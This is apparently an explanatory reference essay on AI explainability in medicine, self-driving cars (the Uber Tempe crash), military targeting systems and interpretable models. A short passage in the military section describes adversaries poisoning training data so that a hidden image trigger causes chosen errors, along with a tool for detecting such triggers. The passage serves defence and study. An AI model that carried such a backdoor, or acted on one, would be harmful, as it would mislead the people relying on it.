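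*Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (2026) transcribes a public event in March at which FDA staff answered questions about the guidance. They said that software built on a large language model may meet the condition if it sufficiently enables the professional to review the basis of its recommendations. They had no specific advice on what user testing would demonstrate this. Software that gives a single risk score does not strictly qualify for the exemption, but FDA does not intend to enforce the device rules against it if one score is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions.

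### The explanation duties in the EU AI Act

The version of the European Union's AI Act adopted in 2024 places its duties on "high-risk" systems, including AI medical devices that an outside body must assess before sale. A network that reads X-rays would therefore typically fall under the Act's explanation duties, although it can't qualify for the American exemption.

Article 13 requires the developer to make the system transparent enough for the hospital to interpret its output and use it appropriately. The instructions must state the system's purpose, accuracy and known risks and, "where applicable", give information that helps explain its output. Article 14 requires that the people who oversee the system be able to understand its abilities and limits, watch for automation bias, interpret the output correctly and overrule it.

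These articles require more than an accuracy figure, but a developer doesn't have to state what the network would do on every possible image. Suzuki and Wang show that such an explanation can't always be short. It is less clear how much a doctor must understand to "interpret" an output. A heat map over the X-ray might be enough, or perhaps just a well-documented probability.

Article 86 gives people the right to ask for "clear and meaningful explanations" of a high-risk system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. They can ask the organisation that made the decision if it relied on the system's output and significantly affects them in a way they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The right covers only uses listed in an annex to the Act. In healthcare, these include emergency triage, decisions by public authorities on who is eligible for health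 services, and the pricing of health insurance. The right could therefore help a patient whom triage software ranked too low, but generally not one whose X-ray a network misread, because that network is high-risk as a medical device and not as a listed use.

These duties do not apply yet. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026) reports that an amending law has postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The right in Article 86 depends on the same high-risk category, so patients probably can't rely on it before December 2027 either.

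## What a self-driving car must explain

Networks that steer cars can learn shortcuts, just as X-ray networks do. In 1991 Dean Pomerleau, a graduate student at Carnegie Mellon University, was teaching a neural network to drive a Humvee. Scientific American's *Can We Open the Black Box of AI?* recounts that the network learned from camera images to copy what Pomerleau did at the wheel. On each trip he trained it for a few minutes, then let it steer by itself. This went well until the Humvee swerved to one side as it approached a bridge, and Pomerleau had to grab the wheel to avoid a crash.

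He couldn't find the cause in the network's parameters, so he showed the network many different images and recorded how it responded. The responses showed that it had been judging the direction of the road from the grass on either side, and that cue failed at the bridge. The roads he trained it on presumably had grassy edges, so more training on them would not have exposed the fault.

### From the sensors to the brakes

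Pomerleau's network went straight from images to steering. Many later cars split the work into stages. NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), a crash report by the US National Transportation Safety Board, describes the stages in a test car that belonged to the ride-hailing company Uber:

1. **Sensors.** The car had eleven cameras, eight radars and a lidar, which measures distance with laser light.
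2. **Perception.** Software combined the sensor data into a list of objects, tracked each one, and classified it as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicyclist or "other".
3. **Prediction.** The software worked out where each object might go, based on the typical goal of that class of object and on its tracking history, meaning its earlier positions.
4. **Planning.** If a predicted path crossed the car's own, the software changed the car's route or speed.
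5. **Control.** The car carried out the plan with its steering, throttle and brakes.

Each stage passes the next a result that people can name, such as "bicycle" or "travelling in the left lane". An *end-to-end* network merges the stages and converts sensor data directly into driving commands, with training determining what happens in between. One attraction is that it avoids a fixed list of object classes, which discards information that might matter, such as which way a pedestrian is looking.

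How much explanation a person can use depends on how much time they have. A safety driver, who sits at the wheel of a test car to take over if it fails, has a few seconds at most. An engineer can search logs from many drives for faults that have not yet hurt anyone. A crash investigator has months but must explain one specific crash, often with data that only the manufacturer holds. All three had a part in the case of the Uber car.

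### How the Tempe crash unfolded

On the evening of 18 March 2018, the car was driving itself through Tempe, Arizona, at about 45 mph when a woman pushed a bicycle across the road ahead, away from any crosswalk. The car hit her at 39 mph and she died. NTSB reconstructed what the software had computed:

| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
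| 5.2 | Other | Static |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Static |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between static and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Static |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Static, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The car therefore detected her in plenty of time, but whenever the software changed her classification, it stopped using her tracking history. If a person crosses a road at 1.5 metres per second, two positions recorded 0.4 seconds apart differ by 0.6 metres. That is enough to calculate the person's speed and predict that in three seconds they will be 4.5 metres further across, more than the width of a typical lane. Speed can't be calculated from a single position. After each new classification, the software had only one position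 to use, and it usually predicted that she would stay where she was.

When a classification lasted long enough to build up a history, the software predicted her path from that history and a goal. The goal assigned to a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane was to follow the lane, so the software predicted that she would travel alongside the car, not across its path. It never classified her as a pedestrian, and doing so might not have been enough to predict her crossing. Pedestrians away from a crosswalk had no assigned goal, although the software could predict a crossing from their speed if their classification didn't change.

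The software planned to steer around her to the right 1.5 seconds before impact. At 1.2 seconds, it calculated that she would be fully in the car's path and that steering around her would no longer work. It then held back braking for one second, as it did in any emergency, while it checked the hazard or the safety driver took over. Uber had added this delay because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently for no reason. The software didn't alert the driver when the delay began. When the delay ended, the software was allowed to brake hard only if braking could still prevent the collision. Braking no longer could, so the software sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown, with 0.2 seconds left. The driver took hold of the wheel 0.02 seconds before impact.

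The software's errors only partly explain the crash. The NTSB gave the probable cause as the driver's failure to watch the road because her phone distracted her throughout the trip. It found that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. It also blamed Uber's poor risk assessment and weak supervision of drivers, among other factors.

### What the logs could and could not show

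Investigators could trace the errors because the software was modular and had logged its intermediate results under names that people understand. They could trace a wrong prediction to a change of classification, and the late braking to a rule that Uber's engineers had written. They still depended on Uber for the data, and the company supplied records of the car's 39 minutes on public roads and a playback of its sensor data. According to NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, the group that examined the software consisted of one NTSB investigator, one Uber executive and one executive from Volvo, which had built the car.

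The timeline shows that the classification changed from "vehicle" to "other", but not what in the lidar data caused the change. The log shows how the stages affected one another, while the perception stage itself remains opaque.

Uber's engineers used the findings to make the software keep an object's tracking history after a change of classification, and to remove the one-second delay. At NTSB's request, Uber then ran the sensor data from the crash through a version from September 2018. The company reported that this version would have classified the woman correctly about 88 metres away, 4.5 seconds before the original impact, and begun braking more than 4 seconds before it. The result is encouraging, but Uber ran the simulation itself, and the new version contained other changes. Keeping the tracking history would not by itself explain why the software now recognised a pedestrian, so the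 simulation can't show how much that repair contributed.

The engineers could have found the fault earlier by searching the logs for objects whose classification kept changing, since the fault must have produced wrong predictions on many drives that ended safely. Crash statistics would probably not have revealed it, because in 33 of the 37 earlier crashes and incidents involving Uber's cars in self-driving mode, another vehicle had hit the Uber car.

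### What an end-to-end network would leave behind

If an end-to-end network had been driving in Tempe, investigators could have obtained the sensor recordings, the network's parameters and its steering and braking commands. If Uber had kept the exact version of the network, investigators could also have recomputed every activation. But no entry in those records would have read "bicycle" or "static". Investigators might have concluded only that the car held its speed until it was too late, which is accurate but doesn't identify anything to repair.

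They could then have experimented, as Pomerleau did. For example, they could have edited the bicycle out of the recording, or added a crosswalk, and run the network again. If it braked for the woman without the bicycle, the bicycle had made a difference. This works on any network, but someone has to guess which changes to try, and an edited recording may be unlike anything in the training data. Other approaches add the missing names afterwards. CW-Net describes a driving network's decisions in named concepts (see "Expressing decisions in human concepts"), and some driving models generate written reasons (see "Using the model's written reasoning").

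A developer could also train an end-to-end network to output a list of objects alongside its driving commands. The log would then be readable, but the list would explain the driving only if the commands depended on it. The network might list "pedestrian ahead" but base its steering on the grass. In Uber's software, the planning stage received the predictions and had to use them, so the log recorded what influenced the car.

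Named results also have a drawback. Uber's software had to fit a woman pushing a bicycle into one of four classes, and the class then restricted which paths it would predict for her. This design made the crash traceable, but it also helped to cause it. An end-to-end network doesn't have to choose a class, but whether it would have braked would depend partly on whether its training included people crossing in the dark away from crosswalks.

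### What the rules require

Vehicle regulators mostly require manufacturers to record what a car does and to show that it is safe overall, rather than to explain why it made a particular decision. TRL's *Regulatory preparation for ADS approval*, a presentation by a British transport research company, compares the recorder in an automated car to an aircraft's "black box" flight recorder. The car's recorder logs time-stamped events, including when the driving system brakes or signals, so that investigators can reconstruct what the car did before, during and after a collision or near miss.

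A United Nations vehicle forum adopted the first worldwide rules for fully automated driving on 24 June 2026. GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle rules, lists them as UN Regulation No. 185 and Global Technical Regulation No. 26. The Korea Herald's *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* explains that there are two because the countries belong to two agreements. Under the 1958 agreement, a car approved in one country can be sold in the others without further checks. The United States, Canada and China voted for the rules under a 1998 agreement that has no such mutual recognition. The secretary of the UN working party behind the rules expected them to enter into force in January 2027.

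The rules apply a demanding standard. Driving must match or exceed that of a competent human driver, as WAM's *New global rules clear road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports, and manufacturers need audited safety management and must keep monitoring their cars on the road. The main evidence is a *safety case*, which Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes as a structured, evidence-based argument that the vehicle is safe enough to sell. A meeting record in UNECE's *Automated Driving Systems* (2026) notes that the drafts relied more on this argument, and on monitoring, than on pass/fail tests. (How many miles of driving a statistical proof of safety would take is a matter for "Deciding whether an opaque model is needed".)

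None of these duties requires a manufacturer to explain an individual decision. But a manufacturer could include explanations in its safety case, for example to show that its network responds to pedestrians rather than to crosswalk stripes. An authority might also ask for such evidence if it found the manufacturer's argument weak.

The rules do require cars to store safety-relevant data. UNECE's *ADS* (2026), a correction to the draft from April, made camera images mandatory from 7 seconds before a triggering event to 7 seconds after it. If the impact in Tempe had been the trigger, that window would have covered everything from the first radar detection onwards. The images would have shown a woman with a bicycle, but not that the software had classified her as "other". An investigator still needs the manufacturer's own logs unless the stored data also include such intermediate results.

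The European Union has an approval procedure for the driving systems of fully automated vehicles. For less automated ones, the European Commission relies on UN Regulation 157, which covers systems that keep a car in its lane and is compulsory in the EU. That regulation also requires a data recorder, as UNECE's *EDR/DSSAD informal group status report to GRVA* confirms. The explanation duties in the EU AI Act don't apply directly to cars, because vehicles are regulated through approval law. The Commission only has to take the Act's requirements into account when it writes new vehicle rules. Article 86 of the Act gives people a right to an explanation for certain listed uses, but cars are not among them.

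The United States has less federal regulation. Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) reported in May that no federal safety rule for automated driving was in force. After the Tempe crash, NTSB recommended that the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates vehicle safety, require companies to submit a safety self-assessment before testing on public roads. NHTSA acknowledged the recommendation in a letter (NHTSA, 2020). In 2021, it ordered companies to report crashes involving automated driving, which gives it facts about the crashes but not about why the software acted as it did. In January 2026, NHTSA (2026) asked for public comments on the draft UN rules, partly to inform possible rules of its own. The American vote in June did not by itself make the UN rules US law.

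### Who should see the explanation

Some people want explainability by design, meaning driving software built from the start so that people can follow its decisions. The Tempe crash is a good argument for this, because investigators identified specific faults that engineers could repair without first working out what the software was representing.

A common objection is that explanations can overload a driver. At 45 mph a car covers 20 metres a second, so a driver who reads a screen for two seconds travels 40 metres without watching the road. In Tempe the classification changed several times in little more than a second, and it was never "pedestrian". A screen that displayed every change would have drawn the driver's eyes to the console without identifying the pedestrian.

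During a drive, a warning is more useful to a safety driver than an explanation. Volvo had fitted the car with a collision warning and automatic emergency braking, but both switched off when Uber's system was driving, and Uber enabled them during automated driving only after the crash. Even an alert at the start of the one-second delay would have given the driver 1.2 seconds of warning instead of 0.2. Explanations are more useful to her before the drive. If she knows that the software has trouble with people who cross outside a crosswalk, she can watch for them.

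The objection therefore applies to what a car displays while moving, and is no reason to log less. Uber's car could have stored every classification without showing any to the driver. A robotaxi with nobody at the wheel has no driver to overload, but engineers and investigators still need the log.

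## What military systems must explain

Armed forces use black-box models at several points between collecting images and firing a weapon, and a different person needs to understand the model at each point. The EU AI Act excludes military use, so any duty to explain has to come from the laws of war, a country's own military policy or a future treaty.

### Who must understand what before an attack

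Some models only help analysts search through data. In *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program*, Gunning and Aha describe intelligence analysts who receive recommendations from an algorithm, many of them false alarms, and must decide which to report and which to pursue. If a model labels a video "two trucks loading", the analyst needs to know which part of the video led to that label, and whether it supports or contradicts what she already believes about the site. Someone who hasn't seen the video may later use her report to help choose a target.

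Other models recommend targets for a person to approve. That person needs to know what evidence identifies the target, how old the evidence is, who else is nearby and what information the model lacked. For example, a model that finds missile launchers in satellite images may have no data on whether families have moved into the building next door.

The US military calls a weapon autonomous if, "once activated, [it] can select and engage targets without further intervention" by an operator (2012 policy, quoted by the Federation of American Scientists). Because nobody reviews each target, the commander has to know before switching the weapon on which objects it will attack, where and for how long, and which harmless objects it tends to mistake for targets.

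The boundaries are less clear in practice, and Tan (2026) complains in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* that no one can agree on what "autonomous weapons" means. An operator who has ten seconds to approve a target and sees only a label formally makes the decision, but can base it only on trust in the software. American Patriot crews were in roughly this position in 2003.

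### The Patriot shootdowns

Patriot is a ground-based system that tracks objects by radar and fires missiles at those it classifies as threats. Programmers wrote its classification rules instead of training a neural network, so engineers could read the rules, but the crews saw mainly the results. According to MIT Technology Review, these appeared as icons on a screen.

Late on 22 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado jet returning to its base in Kuwait, killing two airmen. According to a British accident summary reproduced by The Register (2004), the system had wrongly identified the jet as an Iraqi anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radars. In a second incident, the software classified an American jet as a ballistic missile, and the jet was shot down on its way back to the aircraft carrier Kitty Hawk, killing its pilot, Nathan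 White.

The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, identified several shortfalls. The system for identifying friendly aircraft, which exchanges coded signals with them, "performed very poorly". Patriot batteries had weak links to other radars and sometimes even to their own headquarters, so a crew could be largely on its own. The operating procedure was mostly automatic, and the Army had trained crews to trust the software. Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) quotes an Army briefing that lists training as another cause. Officers had spent 12 years preparing mainly for ballistic missiles, and some of the skills they needed to keep track of other aircraft had atrophied.

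Automatic firing suits a war with heavy missile attacks, but in this one Patriot engaged nine missiles, while friendly aircraft made about 41,000 flights. Patriot also shot down two of those aircraft. That is only one fatal mistake in about 20,000 flights, yet two of its eleven targets were friendly. The crews needed to know how often a "missile" label was wrong in these conditions, which is different from how often the software mistook an aircraft for a missile.

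A display showing that a "missile" label depended only on, say, speed and descent might have helped an operator notice that a landing jet could look similar. But the operator would also have needed time and a second source of information. The Board recommended more operator control, with new software, displays and training. It also recommended repairing the identification system and providing safe return corridors for aircraft, neither of which requires explaining the software. The Board often had too little data to establish exact causes, and its full report is classified.

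### What DARPA's programme found

DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, launched its Explainable AI programme in May 2017. Gunning and Aha say it aimed to create AI systems that can explain their rationale to a user, describe their strengths and weaknesses, and convey how they will behave in future. Eleven teams built such systems, and a twelfth studied the psychology of explanation. The builders could modify a neural network to learn more understandable features, start with a more readable model, or experiment on a finished black box to infer an understandable model that approximates it.

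The programme had two challenge areas, data analytics and autonomy. Data analytics covered problems like the analyst's flagged video. In the autonomy area, an operator sent simulated vehicles on missions, then read an explanation of their behaviour and decided which tasks to delegate next time. As Gunning and Aha describe them, neither area required users to approve an attack.

In the planned user tests, people did a task under four conditions: with full explanations, with partial explanations, with the same system but no explanations, and with a separate state-of-the-art system that had no explanation feature. Comparing the same system with full explanations and with none isolates the effect of the explanations. Including the separate system can show whether making a system explainable has made it less useful. The researchers measured users' satisfaction, their performance and whether they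 trusted the system appropriately. They also tested each user's *mental model*, or idea of how the system works, for example by asking them to predict what it would do.

*Explainable AI (XAI)*, a set of slides by DARPA's Matt Turek from late in the programme, summarises results from 12,700 participants, of whom 1,900 were guided by a researcher and the rest worked alone. Users preferred systems that explained their decisions. But explanations improved performance only on tasks difficult enough for people to need the help, and the effort of interpreting them could make performance worse. Explanations helped more when the AI was wrong, and were especially valuable in unusual cases. That last result is encouraging for situations like Patriot's, although the slides give no effect sizes for any of these conclusions.

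In one of the studies, researchers at Rutgers University and GE Healthcare showed radiologists an algorithm's diagnosis of a collapsed lung, a common battlefield injury, along with examples chosen to teach them why it had reached that diagnosis. The radiologists could predict the algorithm's answer better than they could predict the patient's condition. Understanding how the algorithm behaved was not enough, because doctors also need to know when it is wrong.

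Turek reports benefits for developers as well. One team's technique checks whether a network bases its answer on the same kind of evidence it used in training. The technique raised accuracy from 87.5% to 88.9% on images of similar aircraft types. In work on self-driving cars, users' trust rose more when they could advise the system than when they only received explanations. But the Patriot crews already trusted their system, and more trust is an improvement only if the system deserves it.

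*Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, And Bad Mental Models*, by a team from the programme, is less optimistic. It reports that explanations must be closely tailored to their scenario, and that many agents that appeared to perform well were too brittle to explain. Hoffman et al. (2023) add that, according to reviews of the field, many machine-generated explanations are superficial and give users only hints about how a system works.

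### What US policy requires

Directive 3000.09 is the main American policy on autonomy in weapons. The current public version, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), requires technologies and data sources to be "transparent to, auditable by, and explainable by relevant personnel", to a degree that fits the possible consequences of a mistake. In an annotated copy from the American think tank CNAS (2023), Paul Scharre notes that this wording was new and links it to the rise of deep neural networks.

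The clause requires that people be able to explain the technology, not that the weapon give a reason for each target. If "relevant personnel" means an engineer at headquarters, a weapon might comply even if its operator can't explain the technology. The operator's display must be "readily understandable", give feedback on the system's status and have clear procedures for switching functions on and off. A crew could have such a display and still not know why the software classified a particular jet as a missile.

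The directive also incorporates the department's five principles from 2020, that AI should be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. "Traceable" means that relevant staff have an "appropriate understanding" of the technology and how the department developed it, with auditable methods, data sources and documentation. Good records could satisfy much of this without explaining any single decision. A separate software rule from 2026 uses the word similarly. MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development* reports that teams must record which models, versions and significant datasets they used, so that others can trace the AI-driven parts.

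Much of the directive concerns testing and limits. Weapons must work in realistic conditions against enemies who adapt. They must complete an attack within the time and area the commander intended. If they can't, they must stop or ask the operator. Senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before development and again before use, but Breaking Defense reports that the deputy secretary can waive these reviews for "urgent military need". Weapons that defend bases or crewed ships against sudden attack don't need the reviews if an operator supervises them and they target objects, not people. The directive covers only weapons, so an analyst's search tool may fall outside it, although the AI principles apply to the department's AI more widely.

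These rules are under revision. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* reports that a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered an update within 90 days and a review every year. The deadline was 3 September, but the Pentagon does not seem to have published a new version by early December. US Senator Gallego (2026) wrote to the defence secretary about the risk that a quick rewrite would shorten testing or reduce human judgement over force. His questions, listed by his office, include how the new directive would prevent autonomous or AI-enabled systems from firing on American troops.

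The Pentagon had already revised its targeting doctrine in April. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report, quotes the doctrine's vision of "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", replacing those where a human initiates them. A Pentagon official replied that a human is always in the loop for critical decisions. The doctrine calls for "unambiguous ethical guidelines" on AI-enhanced decisions but doesn't provide them.

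### The Red Cross and the UN talks

The International Committee of the Red Cross wants binding international rules that keep humans in control of the use of force. *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots*, an Associated Press report carried by WFTV, quotes the Red Cross's warning that autonomous weapons can be "unpredictable", unlike a bullet with a distinct trajectory. In 2021 the Red Cross called for a ban on autonomous weapons whose effects people cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain. This standard applies to a weapon's effects and not directly to its parameters, so a commander might meet it with an opaque network if he could reliably foresee what the weapon would hit and explain it afterwards.

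Governments discussed such weapons in Geneva in November 2026, at a review conference of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) reports that they had a UN expert group's report with "elements for an instrument", which could have served as the basis for a treaty. Seven countries, including Brazil and Austria, proposed negotiating one. About 100 countries supported binding rules, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the proposal. The convention works by consensus, so any one of its 128 members can block an agreement.

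The talks ended on 21 November with an agreement to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, which might not be binding. They therefore created no international duty to make autonomous weapons explainable.

### Explanations or tested reliability

The laws of war require attackers to distinguish civilians from fighters. Suppose a network learned to recognise fighters from photographs that soldiers took at checkpoints. It might respond to the checkpoint instead of the weapons, much as the X-ray networks responded to the hospital, and flag a civilian waiting there as a fighter. A faithful explanation would show that the network had relied on the checkpoint barrier, revealing the mistake before anyone fired.

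Attackers must also judge proportionality, meaning whether the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage. An explanation of why a model labelled something a target doesn't settle this. NDTV describes a strike on an elementary school beside a naval base in the Iranian city of Minab, which killed an estimated 120 children and which the Pentagon is investigating. The report doesn't link the strike to AI. But even if a model identified such a base correctly, a faithful explanation of the label could give the commander no information about the school.

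Explanations may matter most for assigning responsibility. Human Rights Watch and two other organisations warn that autonomous weapons could erode accountability for unlawful attacks. If a commander approves a label that the software did not explain, he can blame the software, and its developer can answer that the commander made the decision. If there were a record of the reasons the software showed him, investigators could judge whether he should have noticed a problem. Using such a record against an operator could be unfair if he had no time to read the reasons.

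Patriot is also good evidence for the view that testing matters more. Engineers could read its rules, but it still shot down friendly aircraft. Realistic tests with thousands of friendly flights might have exposed the danger. Training exercises had already revealed the identification system's poor performance, the Board notes, but nobody had fixed it.

Limits on a weapon's use reduce how much people need to understand about it. A weapon that may attack only incoming missiles, over open sea, for ten minutes will meet far fewer kinds of object than one that looks for fighters in a city. The commander needs an explanation only of how it behaves in those conditions.

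Testing is a weaker substitute for explanation when a system is used in conditions unlike those of the tests. Project Agincourt, the Pentagon's new programme for buying autonomous systems, relies heavily on measured performance. The programme's leaders write in MeriTalk's *Pentagon Details New Acquisition Model for Autonomous Warfare* that "competitions, exercises and combat performance" will determine which systems expand. Such results show how often a weapon worked, but the success rate may not carry over to a city where fighters dress like civilians. Explanations of the weapon's decisions are more valuable there because they may reveal which cue it depends on before that cue fails.

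### Secrecy, scarce data, deception and time

Secrecy makes explanations and test results harder to check. The NTSB published a detailed timeline of the Tempe crash, but the full Patriot report is classified and the Pentagon hasn't released its new targeting doctrine. Militaries also have reason to restrict explanations, because an enemy who learns that a model recognises launchers by the shape of their exhaust can cover the exhaust or build decoys with the same shape.

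Real combat provides few examples to learn from. The Board counted eight of Patriot's nine missile engagements as successes and the ninth as a probable success. Even if all nine succeeded, a system that fails 28% of the time would have about a 1 in 20 chance of the same result. Exercises and simulations can supply more cases, but their designers have to guess what an enemy will do.

Enemies also try to mislead the model. They may tamper with its training data so that it makes a chosen mistake whenever a certain pattern, called a trigger, appears in an image. Turek describes a tool from Carnegie Mellon University that generates altered images to help a person find such triggers. As of September 2020, a person using the tool did better than automated detectors alone. The team also found that an attacker doesn't need the exact trigger, so someone other than the original saboteur could exploit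 the weakness. Explanations are less helpful against a good decoy, because an explanation may accurately show that a network identified a wooden tank by its gun barrel and tracks without revealing that the tank is fake.

Time pressure limits how operators can use this information. Under the new targeting doctrine, AI is expected to shorten the "sensor to shooter cycle", which could leave less time for a person to question a recommendation. Even with enough time, operators may rely too much on the machine (see "Testing whether explanations help people catch errors"). Like a safety driver, a missile-defence crew may have to learn the software's weaknesses beforehand, so it knows when to ask headquarters about expected flights.

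## Deciding whether an opaque model is needed

A team building a model for a hospital, a car or a weapon can choose an interpretable model, train an opaque one and explain it afterwards, or train an opaque one and rely on performance tests alone. Teams often combine these approaches, but a team that starts with a neural network may never find out whether it needed one.

### Rudin's case for interpretable models

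Rudin wants people to stop explaining black boxes in high-stakes decisions and to use interpretable models instead. She argues that a post-hoc explanation can never match the model everywhere. She also has practical objections, mostly about COMPAS, a tool for predicting re-arrest. COMPAS ignores how serious the current crime is, so judges have to account for that themselves, and they can't tell how far to adjust a score whose workings they can't see. People also make mistakes when they type in its 130 or more factors. If 1% of entries are wrong, about 73% of forms contain at least one error. Using a separate model to explain a black box also gives engineers two models to troubleshoot.

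These objections would matter less if opaque models were more accurate, as many people assume. Rudin calls the trade-off between accuracy and explainability a myth for structured data, that is, tables with meaningful columns such as age or number of past arrests. She points out that DARPA had no data behind the chart in its Explainable AI programme announcement, which showed accuracy falling as explainability rises. In 2018 the credit-scoring company FICO held a contest that asked entrants to build a black box and then explain it. One team instead submitted an interpretable model, which predicted defaults as well as the black boxes did and won a prize.

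Her other main example is a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, including manhole fires. On a fixed dataset, the algorithms her team tried differed by at most 1%. The team gained much more by reading the results, finding errors in the data and correcting them. In *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, Rudin (2025) recalls that the city's power engineers could comment on a simple model and that this helped to fix the dataset. An opaque model would have given them little to comment on.

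Rudin wrote in 2018 that she had not yet found a high-stakes application that needed a complete black box. She had worked on applications in healthcare, criminal justice, energy and finance, where much of the data comes in tables, so her experience is weaker evidence about self-driving cars or reconnaissance images.

She suggests two rules. The stricter one would forbid a black box for certain decisions if an equally accurate interpretable model exists. The milder one would require anyone who introduces a black box to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task. The milder rule would at least force companies to try interpretable methods. They have little reason to do so now, because they could not charge much for a model as simple as three short rules about age and past crimes.

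Interpretable models also take more work to build. The program that found those three rules looks for the list with the lowest value of (share of training cases it gets wrong) + λ × (number of rules). If λ is 0.01, an extra rule has to correct at least 1% of the cases. The number of possible lists is enormous, but the program proved which one was best in under a minute on the Florida data. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (Vidal and Ferry, 2026) reports that the best solvers for one broad class of such search problems are now between a thousand and a million times faster than in the early 2000s, partly because of better hardware.

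### Many good models, some of them simple

Rudin also has a theoretical reason to expect simple models to do well. In 2001 the statistician Leo Breiman observed that many different models often fit the same data about equally well. He named this the *Rashomon effect*, after Akira Kurosawa's film in which four characters give different accounts of the same crime. Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019), in *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes*, define the *Rashomon set* as every model *f* of a given type for which

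L(*f*) ≤ L(best) + θ

L is the model's average error on the training data, "best" is the model with the lowest error, and θ is how much extra error the user will accept. If the best model misclassifies 200 of 1,000 patients and θ is 0.01, the set contains every model that misclassifies 210 or fewer.

Many models tend to be about as accurate as the best one when the outcome is partly random. Two patients with identical records may fare differently, in which case no model can be right about both. If the best model has an error rate of 20%, chance alone would typically shift its count of mistakes by about 13 from one sample of 1,000 patients to the next, so ten extra mistakes are weak evidence that another model is worse. If the best model made only ten mistakes, chance would shift the count by about three, and a model with ten more would look clearly worse.

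A large set of models is likely to contain a simple one. Suppose a complicated model in the set gives an estimate of risk that wiggles up and down with age. Smoothing out the wiggles changes each prediction slightly, so if the set contains every model that close to the original, it contains the smoothed model.

Semenova and colleagues tested part of this idea on 52 public datasets, using decision trees of increasing depth and polynomials of increasing degree. In all 52, the error fell as they allowed more complicated models and then levelled off, after which extra complexity mainly added poor models to the pool. As a quick check, they suggest running several standard algorithms, such as logistic regression, boosted trees and a neural network, to see whether they perform alike. If they do, the set of accurate models is probably large and a search for a simple one is worth the effort.

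None of this guarantees that a simple model exists. The argument holds only if some simple type of model can come close to the complicated one, and there may be no known type that can do so for raw pixels. Models with the same average accuracy can also disagree about a particular patient, and they can all learn the same flaw from the data, as the pneumonia models did with asthma.

### One curve for each input variable

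A generalised additive model is often the best interpretable model for a table. The readable pneumonia model was of this type, with extra terms for pairs of inputs. The basic version has no pairs and just adds the scores from its curves to a fixed baseline. For three variables:

score = baseline + *f*₁(*x*₁) + *f*₂(*x*₂) + *f*₃(*x*₃)

If the model predicts a yes/no outcome, the score is in log odds, and the risk is 1 / (1 + e^−score).

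Suppose that a hospital wants to know which patients on a ward will need intensive care within a day. The baseline is −3.0, and these invented values are points on the three curves:

| Age | Score | Heart rate | Score | Blood oxygen | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | −0.4 | 50 | +0.5 | 98% | −0.3 |
| 60 | 0 | 75 | −0.2 | 93% | +0.4 |
| 80 | +0.6 | 120 | +0.9 | 88% | +1.3 |

An 80-year-old with a heart rate of 120 and blood oxygen of 93% scores −3.0 + 0.6 + 0.9 + 0.4 = −1.1, which means a risk of 25%. With a heart rate of 75, the same patient would score −2.2, a risk of 10%. The doctor can see how much the fast heart rate matters, and the explanation is faithful because the model computes its answer from these numbers.

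The heart rate curve is high at both ends because a very slow pulse and a very fast one are both bad signs. Logistic regression can't represent this because it has to use a straight line. Rudin thinks Breiman saw a conflict between simplicity and accuracy partly because he counted only models like logistic regression and basic decision trees as simple.

A model that only adds separate scores can't capture how variables interact. A heart rate of 120 adds 0.9 whatever the patient's oxygen level, even if a fast heart rate and low oxygen together are far more dangerous than either alone. In the extreme case of the car's network from the start of this reference, no additive model can flag "exactly one sensor detects something", for the same reason that a single weighted sum can't. A model with one extra term for the camera and radar together can do it exactly. But 46 input variables, as in the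 pneumonia study, form 1,035 pairs, too many charts for a doctor to read, so developers select a few pairs. *BAM* (2026) simplifies the terms for pairs and reports accuracy comparable to standard additive models and close to that of models with unrestricted pairs.

Even a readable model can mislead someone who reads it by eye. *No silver bullet* argues that decision trees and rule lists often give reasons that include unnecessary conditions. For example, a tree might first check whether the patient is over 60 and then, on both branches, raise an alarm if blood oxygen is below 90%. For an older patient, the path to the alarm reads "over 60 and low oxygen", although age made no difference. Software can quickly remove such conditions from the reasons given by trees and rule lists, so interpretable models remain worth using if their reasons are checked.

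### How much accuracy a readable model costs

For tabular data, the evidence mostly supports Rudin. The strongest opaque models are usually boosted decision trees, which add up the outputs of many trees. *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) notes that they generally outperform deep networks on tabular data, and that additive models remain competitive with deep networks, particularly on small datasets.

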